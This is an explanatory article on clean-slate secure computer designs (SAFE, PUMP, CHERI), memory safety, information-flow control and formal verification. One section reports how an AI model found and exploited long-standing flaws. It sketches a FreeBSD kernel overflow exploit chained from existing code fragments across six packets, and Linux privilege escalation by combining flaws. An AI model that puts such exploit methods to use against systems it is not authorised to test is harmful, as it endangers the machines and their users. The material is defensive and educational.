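# Clean-slate secure computer architectures and the case for verified software foundations

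## Why ordinary computers are hard to secure

In clean-slate computer security research, engineers redesign processors, operating systems and programming languages so that whole classes of attack no longer work. Vendors usually ship a system and then patch its security holes one by one as people find them. To judge whether a redesign could do better, it helps to know how a conventional computer divides its work and which parts everything else depends on.

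The bottom layer of a computer is the processor, which executes instructions, small steps such as adding two numbers or copying a value to memory. The next layer is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls when each program runs, which memory it may use and which files it may open. Libraries are shared code for tasks such as decoding video or encrypting traffic, which programs load instead of containing their own. Applications such as browsers and mail servers are the top layer. The processor runs the kernel in a privileged mode and all other software in an ordinary mode. The kernel keeps a map of the memory each program can reach, and in ordinary mode the processor blocks any access outside that map.

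Memory maps protect programs from one another and the kernel from programs, but nothing protects programs from the kernel, which runs in privileged mode and can rewrite the maps. A flaw in any part of the kernel, even a rarely used network service or the driver for an old device, can therefore give an attacker access to every file and every running program. Libraries pose a milder version of the same problem. A library normally has all the rights of the application that loads it, so a flaw in a video decoder can expose whatever else that application keeps in memory.

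### Trust and privilege

Security engineers use the term *trusted computing base* for all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. "Trusted" here means that people have to rely on these components, whether or not they are trustworthy. On an ordinary system, the trusted computing base for keeping one user from reading another's files includes the processor, the whole kernel with its drivers, and every program that runs with an administrator's rights.

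One way to limit the damage is *least privilege*, the principle that each part of a system should have only the rights its job requires. A video decoder, for example, has to read a compressed file and write out pictures, but it doesn't need access to the network or the user's letters. In *Verification Challenges of Pervasive Information Flow*, Benjamin Pierce (2012) acknowledged that least privilege is hard to measure. He thought it feasible to find the smallest set of rights for a fixed collection of components. But designers want a way to tell which of two different designs for the same task comes closer to the ideal, and he left that as an open challenge.

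The system must also enforce access rights. In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a resource. It had to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test completely. Ordinary kernels check accesses, but they are far too large to meet the third requirement. Their size also undermines the other two, because a flaw anywhere in a large kernel may let an attacker alter or bypass the checks.

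Ordinary kernels also tend to grant access based on which user is running the program. Any code that runs in the user's name can therefore open any file the user can, including code that an attacker has just taken over. An alternative is the *capability*, an unforgeable token that names a resource and carries the right to use it in stated ways, e.g., to read one particular file. A decoder whose only capability is for its input file cannot open the user's letters, whichever user runs it.

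### Twenty bytes in a sixteen-byte buffer

Suppose a programmer sets aside a 16-byte stretch of memory, called a buffer, to hold a name. The programmer forgets to check that the input fits, so the program copies in whatever arrives from the network. If the buffer occupies addresses 1000 to 1015 and an attacker sends 20 bytes, the last four land at addresses 1016 to 1019.

The compiler's arrangement of memory determines what the four extra bytes overwrite. They may overwrite a flag that records whether the user is an administrator, in which case almost any nonzero value will make the attacker one. Or they may overwrite the recorded length of another buffer, so that a small overflow becomes a large one the next time the program uses that buffer. The classic target is the return address. When one piece of a program calls another, the machine stores the address where the first should resume,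 often close to the second's buffers. On a simple 32-bit machine an address takes exactly four bytes, so if it lies directly after the buffer, the attacker can replace all of it and choose where the program resumes. On a 64-bit machine the four bytes replace only half of the address, which can still be enough to divert the program to other code nearby.

The processor doesn't stop any of this because it controls access to memory by the page, typically 4,096 bytes, and the program may write to the whole page. The source code gave the buffer's length as 16, but in a language like C the compiled program usually doesn't store that length with the pointer, which is the address where the buffer begins.

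The program lacks *memory safety*, the property that a program accesses only memory it was given, within its bounds and while it is still allocated. The overflow violates memory safety by going out of bounds. A program can also violate it by using memory after freeing it. This error, called a use after free, can be just as dangerous because the memory may by then hold something else.

Vendors have added defences. Compilers can place a secret value, called a canary, between the buffer and the return address, and add code that stops the program if the value has changed. Operating systems can load code at random addresses so that the attacker does not know where to send the processor. These measures make an attack harder but do not add the missing length check.

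A flaw of this kind was in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers, for 17 years. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how a language model found it. The code, part of a file-sharing service inside the kernel, copies data from a network packet into a 128-byte buffer, starting 32 bytes in. That leaves room for 96 bytes, but the length check allows up to 400, so an attacker can write up to 304 bytes past the end. FreeBSD's compiler setting placed canaries only in functions with arrays of characters, and the programmer had declared this buffer as an array of integers, so the function had no canary. The kernel also loaded at a predictable address, so the model's attack could fill the stack with the addresses of code fragments already in the kernel, each of which started the next when it finished. The chain was too long for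 a single packet, so the model split it across six requests. The last request added the attacker's key to the list of keys that give full control of the machine.

### Why testing does not settle the matter

Programmers test code for such errors, and a few projects test very thoroughly. FFmpeg, a library that many video services use, has for years been a target of fuzzing, i.e., of feeding a program millions of random inputs and watching for crashes. Yet Carlini and colleagues report a 16-year-old flaw in it that every fuzzer had missed. FFmpeg numbers the slices of a video frame and uses the value 65,535 to mean "no slice here". A real frame has a handful of slices. An attacker can build one with 65,536, at which point a genuine slice receives the reserved number and the program writes outside its memory. Random inputs are very unlikely to hit such a case. (The flaw is a modest one, and Carlini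 and colleagues doubt that anyone could turn it into a working attack.)

A proof can cover all inputs at once. It starts from a *specification*, a precise mathematical statement of what a system must do or must never do. For the sixteen-byte program, let *b* be the buffer's starting address, *n* the input length, and *W(n)* the set of addresses the copy writes to. The specification is that for every *n*, *W(n)* contains only addresses from *b* to *b* + 15. The current program writes to addresses *b* to *b* + *n* − 1, so it meets the specification for every *n* up to 16 but not for larger values, such as *n* = 20. If the programmer adds a line that rejects any input longer than 16 bytes, *W(n)* is empty for those inputs, and the program meets the specification for all *n*.

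That argument takes two lines, but an argument about a real kernel takes far more, and people make mistakes in long arguments. Researchers therefore write them in a *proof assistant*, a program such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean that checks every step against the rules of logic. Proving this way that a system, or a mathematical model of it, meets its specification is called *formal verification*.

A checked proof can still mislead. The specification above forbids stray writes, but a program that ignored its input would still satisfy it. The model used in the proof may also differ from the real machine. Greg Morrisett, a programming-language researcher then at Harvard, told Luke Muehlhauser in an interview that for real systems the modelling "will never be sufficient", and that stating what counts as correct may be as complicated as building the system again. He still thought the exercise was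 valuable, partly because it forces engineers to write down their assumptions, which attackers often look for ways to violate.

### What Claude Mythos Preview found in 2026

Such flaws remain even in software that experts have examined for decades. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that made the FreeBSD and FFmpeg findings, and restricted access to it because it was so skilled at attacking software. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic ran copies of the model in containers without internet access, assigned each copy a different source file, and gave it little more than a request to find a vulnerability. They report that the model found flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser.

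The oldest flaw found was a 27-year-old error in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. OpenBSD's network code checked the end of a range of acknowledged data but not the start. A starting value far outside the valid range makes a subtraction overflow, so two contradictory tests both succeed, and the kernel writes through a null pointer and crashes. Anyone who can reach the machine over the network can crash it this way repeatedly. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000.

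The model found remotely triggerable memory errors in the Linux kernel but, after several thousand scans, could not get past the kernel's layered defences to exploit any of them. When it started as an ordinary user, however, it gained full control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two, three or four flaws. Carlini and colleagues conclude that defences which merely make an attack tedious will lose much of their value against such models, while hard barriers will keep theirs. They count randomised kernel addresses among the hard barriers, which is odd because several of their own attacks first used a separate flaw to learn the addresses.

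In Anthropic's best-known comparison, which nobody outside the company has repeated, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, while the company's previous model produced two. But according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), those 181 came from 250 trials, each starting from a known crash, with the browser's sandbox and other outer protections removed.

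People have checked only a small share of the candidate vulnerabilities that Claude models have found. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 candidates, of which it rated 6,202 high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 and judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be truly high or critical. By 2 November, the dashboard of Anthropic (2026), which combines results from all Claude models, listed 37,966 candidates. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376, about one in six, and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after open-source projects, had received 5,087 reports, and Anthropic knew of 629 patches.

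The 94% confirmation rate probably overstates the quality of the unreviewed findings. Help Net Security notes that the firms are unlikely to have received a random sample, and under the definitions in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a confirmed finding may be a duplicate or a bug that the maintainer does not intend to fix. Patrick Garrity, whose employer sells vulnerability data, is more critical in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), where he reports that only 217 entries in Anthropic's public ledger were marked as fixed. He also cites the download tool curl, whose maintainers had received reports without prior human review. Of 34 published reports, they decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to judge nine. Even without the unreviewed candidates, several thousand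 real flaws remain, and finding them has clearly become much easier than repairing them.

Memory errors make up most of the flaws whose details are public. The November dashboard lists 95 entries from the CVE catalogue, the standard public register of vulnerabilities. Of these, 65 (68%) are out-of-bounds reads or writes, or uses of memory after it has been freed. Of the 52 entries rated high or critical, 31 (60%) are memory errors of these kinds. These percentages describe published findings from one company's search of open-source code and do not apply to software in general. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors at first, partly because tools can confirm them automatically and partly because the team knew them best.

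The other entries include logins that an attacker can skip and certificates that an attacker can forge, e.g., in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices. A program can stay within its memory at every step and still accept a forged certificate. Memory safety would therefore have stopped the FreeBSD attack but not the wolfSSL flaw, which can only be identified by comparing the code with a specification of what it is supposed to do.

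### Starting again

Anthropic's researchers have come to doubt that finding flaws one by one can guarantee security. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes their argument for removing code that need not be exposed to attackers, which reduces the risk from all its unknown flaws at once. In OpenSSH, a tool for remote login, strangers could reach 4,500 lines of code for an experimental feature before the program checked whether its owner had turned the feature on. Clean-slate designers apply similar reasoning to the whole computer.

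A *clean-slate* design puts security before compatibility. Its engineers first decide which attacks the machine must make impossible, and they accept that existing programs may need changes or may not run at all. Catalin Hritcu's *CRASH/SAFE* blames much of today's insecurity on trade-offs between security and speed that designers made decades ago. When memory and circuits were expensive, it made sense to build processors that treat a pointer as a bare number, because storing and checking the bounds of every object takes space and time. Designers also put file systems, drivers and network code into one privileged kernel, because switching between protected parts is slow. These choices persisted after the original reasons for them had gone, because later machines had to run the software of earlier ones. Pierce named two changes that justify reconsidering them. Hardware is now so plentiful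 that designers can use some of it for security, and machine-checked proofs have become practical for programs of significant size.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, set up a programme called CRASH (Clean-Slate Design of Resilient, Adaptive, Secure Hosts) to try designing secure computers from scratch. About twenty teams pursued different ideas. Morrisett, who worked in the programme, said the agency was motivated by a feeling that existing methods were not working and a growing recognition that old software, and perhaps old hardware, was a large part of the problem. He reasoned that many low-level attacks would disappear if all critical software were written in languages that rule out buffer overruns.

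SAFE, the project of Morrisett's own team, was among the most radical, with a new processor, operating system and language designed together. Pierce, another member, described the expected attacker as someone who has no physical access to the machine but can run code on it, for example as a plug-in. He hoped the design would block many common attacks but saw no way to be certain of it, so he also wanted least privilege. Morrisett did not expect the world to discard its existing code. He put Windows XP alone at more than 50 million lines and thought rewriting it was unrealistic.

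## SAFE: hardware, operating system and language designed together

SAFE had no old code to preserve. Hritcu says its primary goal was to build a much more secure computer and its secondary goal was to prove it secure. Of the 40 people on the project, 24 worked in industry, mostly at the defence contractor BAE Systems, and 16 worked at the University of Pennsylvania, Harvard and Northeastern. Nine months into the project, DeHon, Karel and colleagues conceded in *Preliminary Design of the SAFE Platform* (2011) that the machine would run slower and use more energy than one built for speed, but they thought many systems should now accept this in exchange for security.

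### Words that carry a type and a tag

On an ordinary processor, a 64-bit word can serve as a number, an address or an instruction, depending on how the program uses it. SAFE stores each word in a 128-bit unit called an atom. Each atom holds 64 bits of data, a 5-bit hardware type and a 59-bit tag, according to the project's final report, *Semantically Aware Foundation Environment (SAFE) for Clean-Slate Design of Resilient, Adaptive Secure Hosts* (Reubenstein, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2016).

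SAFE has 19 hardware types, and the processor checks them on every instruction. An addition needs two integers, a load or store needs a pointer to data, and a jump needs a pointer to code. An attacker who sends machine code over the network only gets integers into memory, and the processor will not execute integers. A program can convert a pointer to an integer but not the reverse, so it cannot forge a pointer. Only a privileged memory allocator creates new pointers.

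Each pointer also records where its block of memory begins and ends. Engineers call this a fat pointer, because the extra information normally makes it longer. SAFE's "low-fat" encoding fits the base, the bounds and the current position into 64 bits. If the program with the sixteen-byte buffer ran on SAFE, the processor would stop the copy at the first write past the end. SAFE handles use after free separately, with a garbage collector, a system service that reclaims a block only when no pointer to it remains.

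An unforgeable pointer is a capability for the memory it names. A program cannot reach data to which it holds no pointer, so programs can safely share one address space. DeHon and colleagues could therefore drop the memory maps that ordinary kernels use for isolation, along with a good deal of complexity that would have needed verifying. CHERI, another project that DARPA funded under CRASH, also protects pointers in the processor.

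The tag is the most unusual part. It can point to a data structure of any size, so it can express a rule such as "only Alice or Bob may read this" or a warning that text came from the network and is unchecked. *A Verified Information-Flow Architecture*, by Azevedo de Amorim, Collins and colleagues, compares this design with earlier processors, many of which attached a single bit to each word to mark it as tainted. Those processors were fast and caught many attacks, but they ignored indirect leaks. SAFE's designers wanted full *information-flow control*, which means labelling data by sensitivity or origin and restricting where anything computed from it may go.

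### One addition, step by step

Suppose a program adds a secret salary of 40,000 to a public bonus of 2,000. Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues write these operands as 40,000@secret and 2,000@public. The program counter, which holds the address of the current instruction, also has a tag, which is public at this point.

While the adder computes 42,000, a separate circuit collects the operation and the tags of the program counter and the two operands. It looks up the combination (add, public, secret, public) in the *rule cache*, a small, fast memory of recent answers. If the combination is there, the lookup is a hit, and the entry supplies the new tags, public for the program counter and secret for the sum. The processor then stores 42,000@secret. Because the lookup runs alongside the addition, the designers expected a hit to add no delay.

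If the combination is missing, the processor suspends the program and starts a trusted piece of software called the fault handler. The handler finds the rule for addition in the current policy:

*L*(result) = *L*₁ ∨ *L*₂

Here *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the labels of the operands, and ∨ gives the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Since secret ∨ public = secret, the handler writes "secret" into the cache as the tag for the result, and the processor runs the addition again, this time with a cache hit. If the policy forbids a combination, the handler adds no entry and the instruction does not complete. The circuit only matches tags and copies the cached result tags, so engineers can change the policy by changing software.

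The team's first demonstration used this mechanism with labels that listed who could read each number. When the program added a number that three parties could read to one that only two of them could read, only those two could read the sum. According to Reubenstein and colleagues, the first addition caused a miss, a later one with the same labels caused a hit, and an attempt to add data that the program had no right to read produced an error.

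### Non-interference

Suppose a malicious program reverses the password "tulip" and sends out "pilut". A filter that searched outgoing messages for the password would find nothing, but anyone who received the message could reverse it. Sending every other letter would also reveal part of the password. Morrisett told Muehlhauser that SAFE had to count both as violations, and that the policy should therefore concern what an outsider can learn. Replacing the password with any other string should not change what the outsider observes. With the password "maple", this program would send "elpam" instead, so it violates the policy.

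This property is *non-interference*, and Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues proved the following version of it. For an observer *o*, two starting inputs are equivalent, written *i*₁ ≈ₒ *i*₂, if they contain the same program and differ only in data that *o* may not see. The machine produces output sequences *t*₁ and *t*₂ from *i*₁ and *i*₂, and [*t*]ₒ is the part of *t* that *o* may see. The machine is non-interfering if, for every *o* and every pair with *i*₁ ≈ₒ *i*₂, [*t*₁]ₒ and [*t*₂]ₒ agree item by item until the shorter one ends. The definition covers all programs, including any that an attacker writes.

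To achieve this, SAFE has to tag the program counter as well as data. A program can leak a secret bit without copying it, by outputting the constant 1 if the bit is set and 0 if it is not. Both constants are public, so tags on data alone would miss this leak, which researchers call an implicit flow. When a program branches on a secret in SAFE, the program counter's tag becomes secret, and the machine adds that tag to the label of every output. The 1 or 0 is therefore labeled secret, and the observer doesn't see it.

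Writes to memory need a stricter rule. If the program counter is secret, the machine blocks any write to a public location. Allowing the write and relabeling the location as secret would not be enough, because the location would stay public in a run where the secret bit is 0 and the write never happens. Later code could exploit the difference between the two runs.

Even full non-interference doesn't prevent every leak. The definition compares outputs only until the shorter sequence ends, so an observer may still learn something from a program stopping. It also ignores *timing channels*, which leak information through how long operations take. DeHon and colleagues therefore called it dangerously misleading to suggest that hostile code can safely handle secrets as long as the machine checks labels on output. They added a second check, called clearance, which stops a program from using a value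 at all unless it has the right to read it. To add two integers, for instance, Alice must have the right to read both.

### An operating system in compartments

SAFE's designers wanted what they called a "zero-kernel" operating system, one without a large kernel that can do anything. They divided the system software into compartments that each have only the rights they need, so an attacker who takes over one still has to break into others to control the machine. Separate components schedule programs, allocate memory, pass messages and manage labels. Running programs share no memory and communicate by copying data over one-way streams.

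A compartment often needs help from another without receiving all of the other's rights, so SAFE provides *gates*. A gate is a pointer to a function together with the authority under which the function runs. Whoever holds the gate can call the function but cannot use its authority for anything else. In an example from DeHon and colleagues, Alice gives an untrusted Bob a gate that encrypts her data and then marks the encrypted copy as public. Bob can publish the encrypted copy but never gains the right to publish the original. Changing authority in this way is slow on most computers, which discourages designers from using many small compartments. The SAFE team expected a gate call to take no longer than an ordinary function call.

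In Muehlhauser's *Benjamin Pierce on clean-slate security architectures*, Pierce named two parts of SAFE that were still all-powerful, the garbage collector and the software that checks policy and fills the rule cache. He believed that everything else could run with limited rights, which would leave less privileged code than even a *microkernel*, an operating-system core that keeps only the functions that need full privilege. The team was still trying to demonstrate this at the time of the interview. Reubenstein and colleagues came to believe that nobody could write a garbage collector for SAFE without giving it special authority to break the label rules.

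### Breeze and Tempest

The team developed a high-level language, Breeze, to find out what it is like to write programs in which every value has a label. In one example, Bob wants a tax program to process his finances but does not trust it, and the company that owns it won't show him the source code. Bob labels his data as his own and lets the program read it. Everything the program computes from that data also has Bob's label, and only Bob has the authority to remove that label. The program can therefore work out his tax but cannot send his income to anyone else.

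In such a language, once a program branches on a secret, everything it does afterwards becomes secret too. Breeze programmers avoid this by enclosing the secret part in a *bracket*. They must choose the label of the bracket's result before the secret part begins, so that the label cannot depend on the secret. When the bracket ends, the program counter gets its old label back. If an error inside a bracket made the program jump elsewhere, the jump could reveal why the error occurred, so Breeze instead returns a special value, "not a value", and continues.

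Useful programs also have to release some information that depends on secrets. A login page has to tell visitors whether their password was right, which violates strict non-interference. Breeze allows this through *declassification*, an explicit operation that lowers a label and requires the owner's authority. Reubenstein and colleagues advise programmers to declassify as late as possible. If the login program removes the label from the password before passing it to a library, a malicious library can send the password out. The program can prevent this by comparing the passwords first and declassifying only the result. Auditors can then concentrate on the places where a program declassifies data.

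The original plan was for programmers to write all applications and most system services in Breeze, and the lowest layer in a small subset of it called Tempest. But values in Breeze never change after they are created, while hardware constantly overwrites its memory, and SAFE's tags came to support policies that Breeze could not express. Tempest became a separate, lower-level language that borrowed ideas from Rust and relied on the processor to catch unsafe operations. It worked well enough for the team to write its demonstrations in it, and the compiler from Breeze to SAFE remained unfinished. Programmers disliked having to specify which of the processor's registers each Tempest function used.

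### What the 2014 proof covers

A proof of non-interference for the whole of SAFE would have had to cover the cache, the fault handler and the labels together. Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues made this manageable by defining three machines in the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq. The abstract machine has the label rules built into each instruction. A second machine behaves identically but keeps the rules in a separate table. The concrete machine, which is closest to the hardware, has only numerical tags, a rule cache and a fault handler. A small compiler generates the handler's code from the second machine's table.

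The SAFE team first proved that the abstract machine is non-interfering. They then proved that the concrete machine *refines* it, meaning that every sequence of outputs from the concrete machine matches one that the abstract machine could produce. Refinement of this kind preserves non-interference, so the concrete machine is non-interfering too. They also proved the converse, that the concrete machine can reproduce everything the abstract one does. Refinement alone would allow a machine whose fault handler never returned, since a machine that produces no output leaks nothing. The theorem applies to any machine code, so nobody has to trust a compiler for the programs that run on the machine.

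But the concrete machine is much simpler than SAFE. Its cache holds one rule, while SAFE's may hold thousands. It has a handful of instructions and divides software into user and kernel modes instead of compartments. It has no declassification, and it halts on any violation. An extended version added memory allocation and labels that name sets of people or programs, with no major change to the proof. The researchers consider concurrency the most important omission. Their machine runs a single program, whereas on a real computer one program may obtain a secret by detecting that another has terminated.

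Pierce told Muehlhauser that the team originally wanted to verify the operating system's running code, as another group had done for a small kernel called seL4. But the code was too large and changed too quickly for a small verification team, so they settled for proving results about models of the core mechanisms and using *property-based random testing* on larger parts.

In this kind of testing, a programmer states a property that should always hold, and a tool checks it on many random inputs. To test non-interference, the tool can generate a random program and two starting states that differ only in their secrets, run both, and compare the public outputs. Any difference is a concrete example of a leak. Ordinary fuzzing would miss most leaks because it detects crashes, and a program that leaks a password usually keeps running. Reubenstein and colleagues credit the method with finding many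 errors early in the design of SAFE's label rules. It can still miss rare cases, as fuzzers did with FFmpeg's 65,536 slices. Pierce considered it a good intermediate step, partly because specifications also contain mistakes, which testing exposes with little effort, but he rated the combination well below a fully verified operating system.

The final report sometimes blurs this distinction. It describes SAFE's operating system as provably secure against buffer overflows and code injection, but the proofs are about models, and the team had no tool for turning those models into code for its new machine. The report's lessons include a warning that verifying a design is different from verifying an implementation.

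### What the team delivered

When the contract ended in 2015, the team had a working prototype but had not manufactured its own processor chip. The processor ran on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. Reubenstein and colleagues also list system services, the two languages, a software simulator, an assembler and a debugger. The system had no drivers for a keyboard or mouse. In a demonstration with a database of army personnel, an ordinary Linux computer handled the network connection and converted SAFE's tagged data into untagged bytes.

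The most ambitious demonstration was a rocket controller. One user, the targeter, proposes a target, a commander approves it, and the targeter fires. The team deliberately left several flaws in the program and then attacked it in four ways:

- An overlong username overflowed a buffer. The processor detected the write past the end, and the thread crashed.
- A second overflow stayed within one block of memory and replaced a pointer to code. The replacement had the type of an integer, so the processor would not jump to it.
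- The targeter typed text that the database interpreted as a command and so marked an unapproved target as approved. The record lacked the tag that served as the commander's signature, and the firing check failed.
- An attacker queried the table of passwords. The query worked, but SAFE replaced every value with an error message before it left the machine.

The bounds check could not stop the second attack because the buffer and the pointer were in the same block, so the hardware types had to stop it. The demonstration also relied on three pieces of correct code, which labelled the passwords secret, granted signatures only after a proper login, and checked for the commander's signature before firing. Since the team chose both the flaws and the attacks, the results confirm that the mechanisms worked as intended but are weak evidence that they would stop attacks the team did not think of.

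Reubenstein and colleagues concluded that non-interference was too strict a standard for useful applications, and called for measures of how much a program leaks and how fast. A program that processes 100 records and reports that 42 of them were secret violates non-interference because the count depends on secret data, even though it reveals nothing about what any record contains. SAFE also enforced the property on each instruction separately, which ruled out some programs that were harmless as a whole. Reubenstein and colleagues also regretted not preparing a more limited machine for actual use, since one that stopped only buffer overflows and code injection would still have been valuable.

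### Tags on ordinary processors

Some of the same researchers took the tag unit out of SAFE and added it to a conventional processor to protect existing C programs without changing their code. They called the result PUMP, the Programmable Unit for Metadata Processing. Like SAFE, it attaches a tag to every word and keeps recent rules in a cache, while software decides what the tags mean. For memory safety, a policy can give each newly allocated block and its pointer the same "colour". The processor allows an access only if the colours match. When the program frees the block, the block's colour changes, so old pointers no longer match.

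Dhawan, Vasilakis and colleagues (2014) reported that the early version of PUMP typically made programs 10 to 40% slower on 28 standard benchmarks when enforcing a single policy. A year later, *Architectural Support for Software-Defined Metadata Processing* (Dhawan, Hriţcu and colleagues, 2015) combined four policies: memory safety, the tracking of untrusted data, the separation of code from data, and control-flow integrity, which keeps a program from jumping to places its author did not intend. With all four active on a simulated processor, programs typically ran less than 10% slower, and peak power rose by less than 10%. The larger increases were in energy use, which rose by up to about 60% in typical cases, and in the area of the on-chip memories, which grew by 110%. None of the four policies guarantees non-interference, which SAFE had aimed for.

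Dover Microsystems sells a commercial descendant of SAFE called CoreGuard. Dover's founder, Jothy Rosenberg, worked on SAFE at BAE. According to the company's account in Turner (2026), *The next cybersecurity battleground is inside the processor*, CoreGuard checks every instruction against programmable "micropolicies" and enforces them before an attack can do damage. Dover also claims that the chip maker NXP engaged it in 2018 for embedded devices, that it holds 17 patents, and that CoreGuard has proved itself in government red-team exercises, in which hired experts play the attacker. Of these three claims, only the red-team one bears on how well CoreGuard resists attack, and its strength as evidence depends on which policies CoreGuard was enforcing and what the attackers were allowed to try.

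## CHERI: pointers the processor protects

The University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International developed CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) under the same DARPA programme as SAFE. It resembles the more limited machine that SAFE's team later regretted not preparing. CHERI has no programmable tags or rule cache, and it can run existing C programs after recompilation and some repairs. Woodruff, Watson and colleagues (2014), in *The CHERI Capability Model*, first added it to the 64-bit MIPS processor architecture. They kept the ordinary page-based memory maps so that software could move to CHERI gradually. Later versions extend Arm processors and RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions.

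### Inside a capability

On an ordinary 64-bit machine, a pointer is a 64-bit address. CHERI replaces it with a 128-bit capability and a separate validity tag. The draft CHERI standard from RISC-V International (2024) assigns the bits as follows:

| Part | Bits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 64 | Where the capability currently points |
| Bounds | 27 | The range of memory it covers, in compressed form |
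| Hardware permissions | 8 | Rights such as read, write and execute |
| Software permissions | 4 | Rights that the operating system or a program defines |
| Type | 1 | Whether the capability is sealed |
| Mode | 1 | Whether code runs with capabilities or plain addresses (optional) |
| Global flag | 1 | Limits where a program may store the capability (optional) |
| Reserved | 22 | Space for later extensions |
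| Validity tag | 1 | Whether the capability is genuine; kept outside the other 128 bits |

Two full 64-bit bounds would not fit. An early version of CHERI stored them uncompressed in 256-bit capabilities, which required a lot of extra hardware. The newer format, somewhat like floating-point numbers, stores 14 bits of the lower bound, 12 bits of the upper bound and one bit that shows whether an exponent is in use. The processor takes the missing upper bits from the address. For the sixteen-byte buffer at addresses 1000 to 1015, the bounds are exactly 1000 and 1016, the first forbidden address after the buffer.

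Bounds are exact for any region smaller than 4,096 bytes. For larger regions, six of the stored bits hold an exponent *E*, and both bounds must be multiples of 2^(*E*+3). A region of one mebibyte (1,048,576 bytes) has *E* = 8, so it must start and end on a multiple of 2,048. Memory allocators have to pad large blocks so that a capability for one block cannot also cover part of its neighbour.

The processor keeps one validity tag for every aligned 16 bytes of memory, stored where programs can't address it. When a program stores a capability with the proper instruction, the processor stores its tag too. Any other write to those 16 bytes, even of a single byte, clears the tag, and no ordinary instruction can simply set it again. If an attacker overwrites half of a return address, the damaged address has no tag, and the processor raises an exception when the program tries to use it.

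### Rights can only shrink

When the machine starts, the processor gives the first software a few root capabilities, which together cover all of memory with every permission. Software derives all other capabilities from these under one central rule, called monotonicity. If *c* is a capability derived from *p*, then

base(*p*) ≤ base(*c*),  top(*c*) ≤ top(*p*),  and  permissions(*c*) ⊆ permissions(*p*).

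An instruction that would break the rule either raises an exception or produces a result without a tag. The kernel can give a program a capability for its whole memory, the allocator can narrow it to one block, and the program can remove the write permission before it passes the block to a library. If the program also clears another permission bit, the library can follow every pointer in a linked structure such as a tree but cannot change anything it reaches. Morello, Arm's version of CHERI, also has a privileged instruction that sets tags directly (Li, Zhang and colleagues, *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel*, 2025). Any software that is allowed to execute this instruction is part of the trusted computing base.

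Now suppose the program with the 16-byte buffer receives its 20 bytes. The processor allows a write to address *A* only if 1000 ≤ *A* < 1016. The first 16 one-byte writes succeed. The 17th goes to 1016, so the processor raises an exception before the byte reaches memory. The operating system then sends the program an error signal, which normally ends it. An attacker can still crash the program this way but can't take it over. Copying eight bytes at a time would not help the attacker, because the processor refuses any access that includes an out-of-bounds byte.

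This protection is only as precise as the bounds that software sets. Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*, note that CHERI compilers by default set bounds around a whole object, not each field inside it. A buffer can therefore overflow into the next field of the same object. The overflow clears the tag of a pointer stored there, but an attacker can still overwrite a flag that marks the user as an administrator. Programmers can ask the compiler for tighter bounds. Meignan--Masson and colleagues measured no slowdown from these, but some C code is incompatible with them. Kernels have even broader capabilities. Li and colleagues point to a macro in the FreeBSD kernel that returns a capability for all physical memory.

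### Sealed capabilities and calls between compartments

If a browser gave an untrusted video decoder an ordinary capability for one of the browser's functions, the decoder could jump into the middle of the function and skip a security check. CHERI prevents this with *sealed* capabilities, which programs cannot modify or use to read or write memory. A common kind is the *sentry*, short for "sealed entry", which points to the start of a function. When a program jumps to a sentry, the processor unseals it and starts the function in a single step, so the caller cannot choose another starting point. The processor can also seal the return address, so the function can use it to return to its caller but cannot change it.

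In the scheme that RISC-V International describes, calls between compartments pass through a small piece of trusted code, the switcher. A call from the browser to the decoder would go like this:

1. The browser jumps to the switcher's sentry.
2. The switcher reads a register that holds a sealed capability for the current thread's trusted stack. Both compartments can read the register, but only the switcher can unseal the capability and use the stack.
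3. The switcher saves the browser's capabilities on that stack, passes the arguments to the decoder and makes sure that no other capabilities go with them.
4. When the decoder finishes, the switcher restores the browser's capabilities and passes back the result.

The kernel decides which thread runs but takes no part in the call, because going through the kernel would be too slow on a system with many compartments. A flaw in the decoder exposes only the memory the decoder can reach, but a flaw in the switcher can expose both compartments in the call.

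Old programs can also run unmodified inside a compartment. An optional "hybrid" mode lets them use plain addresses, and the processor checks each access against one default capability that covers the whole compartment. This protects the rest of the system from the old program but doesn't stop overflows inside it. To stop those, programmers have to recompile the program in "pure capability" mode, in which every pointer is a capability.

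### Memory that a program has freed

Use after free is harder to stop than an overflow. To check bounds, the processor needs only the address and the capability being used. But when a program frees a block, every copy of every pointer to that block should stop working, and those copies may be in other objects, in registers or in the kernel. *CHERI-D Reincarnate* (2026) explains that a capability does not record how long its object lives, so it stays valid after the program frees the object. SAFE had a garbage collector to prevent this, but C programs free memory themselves.

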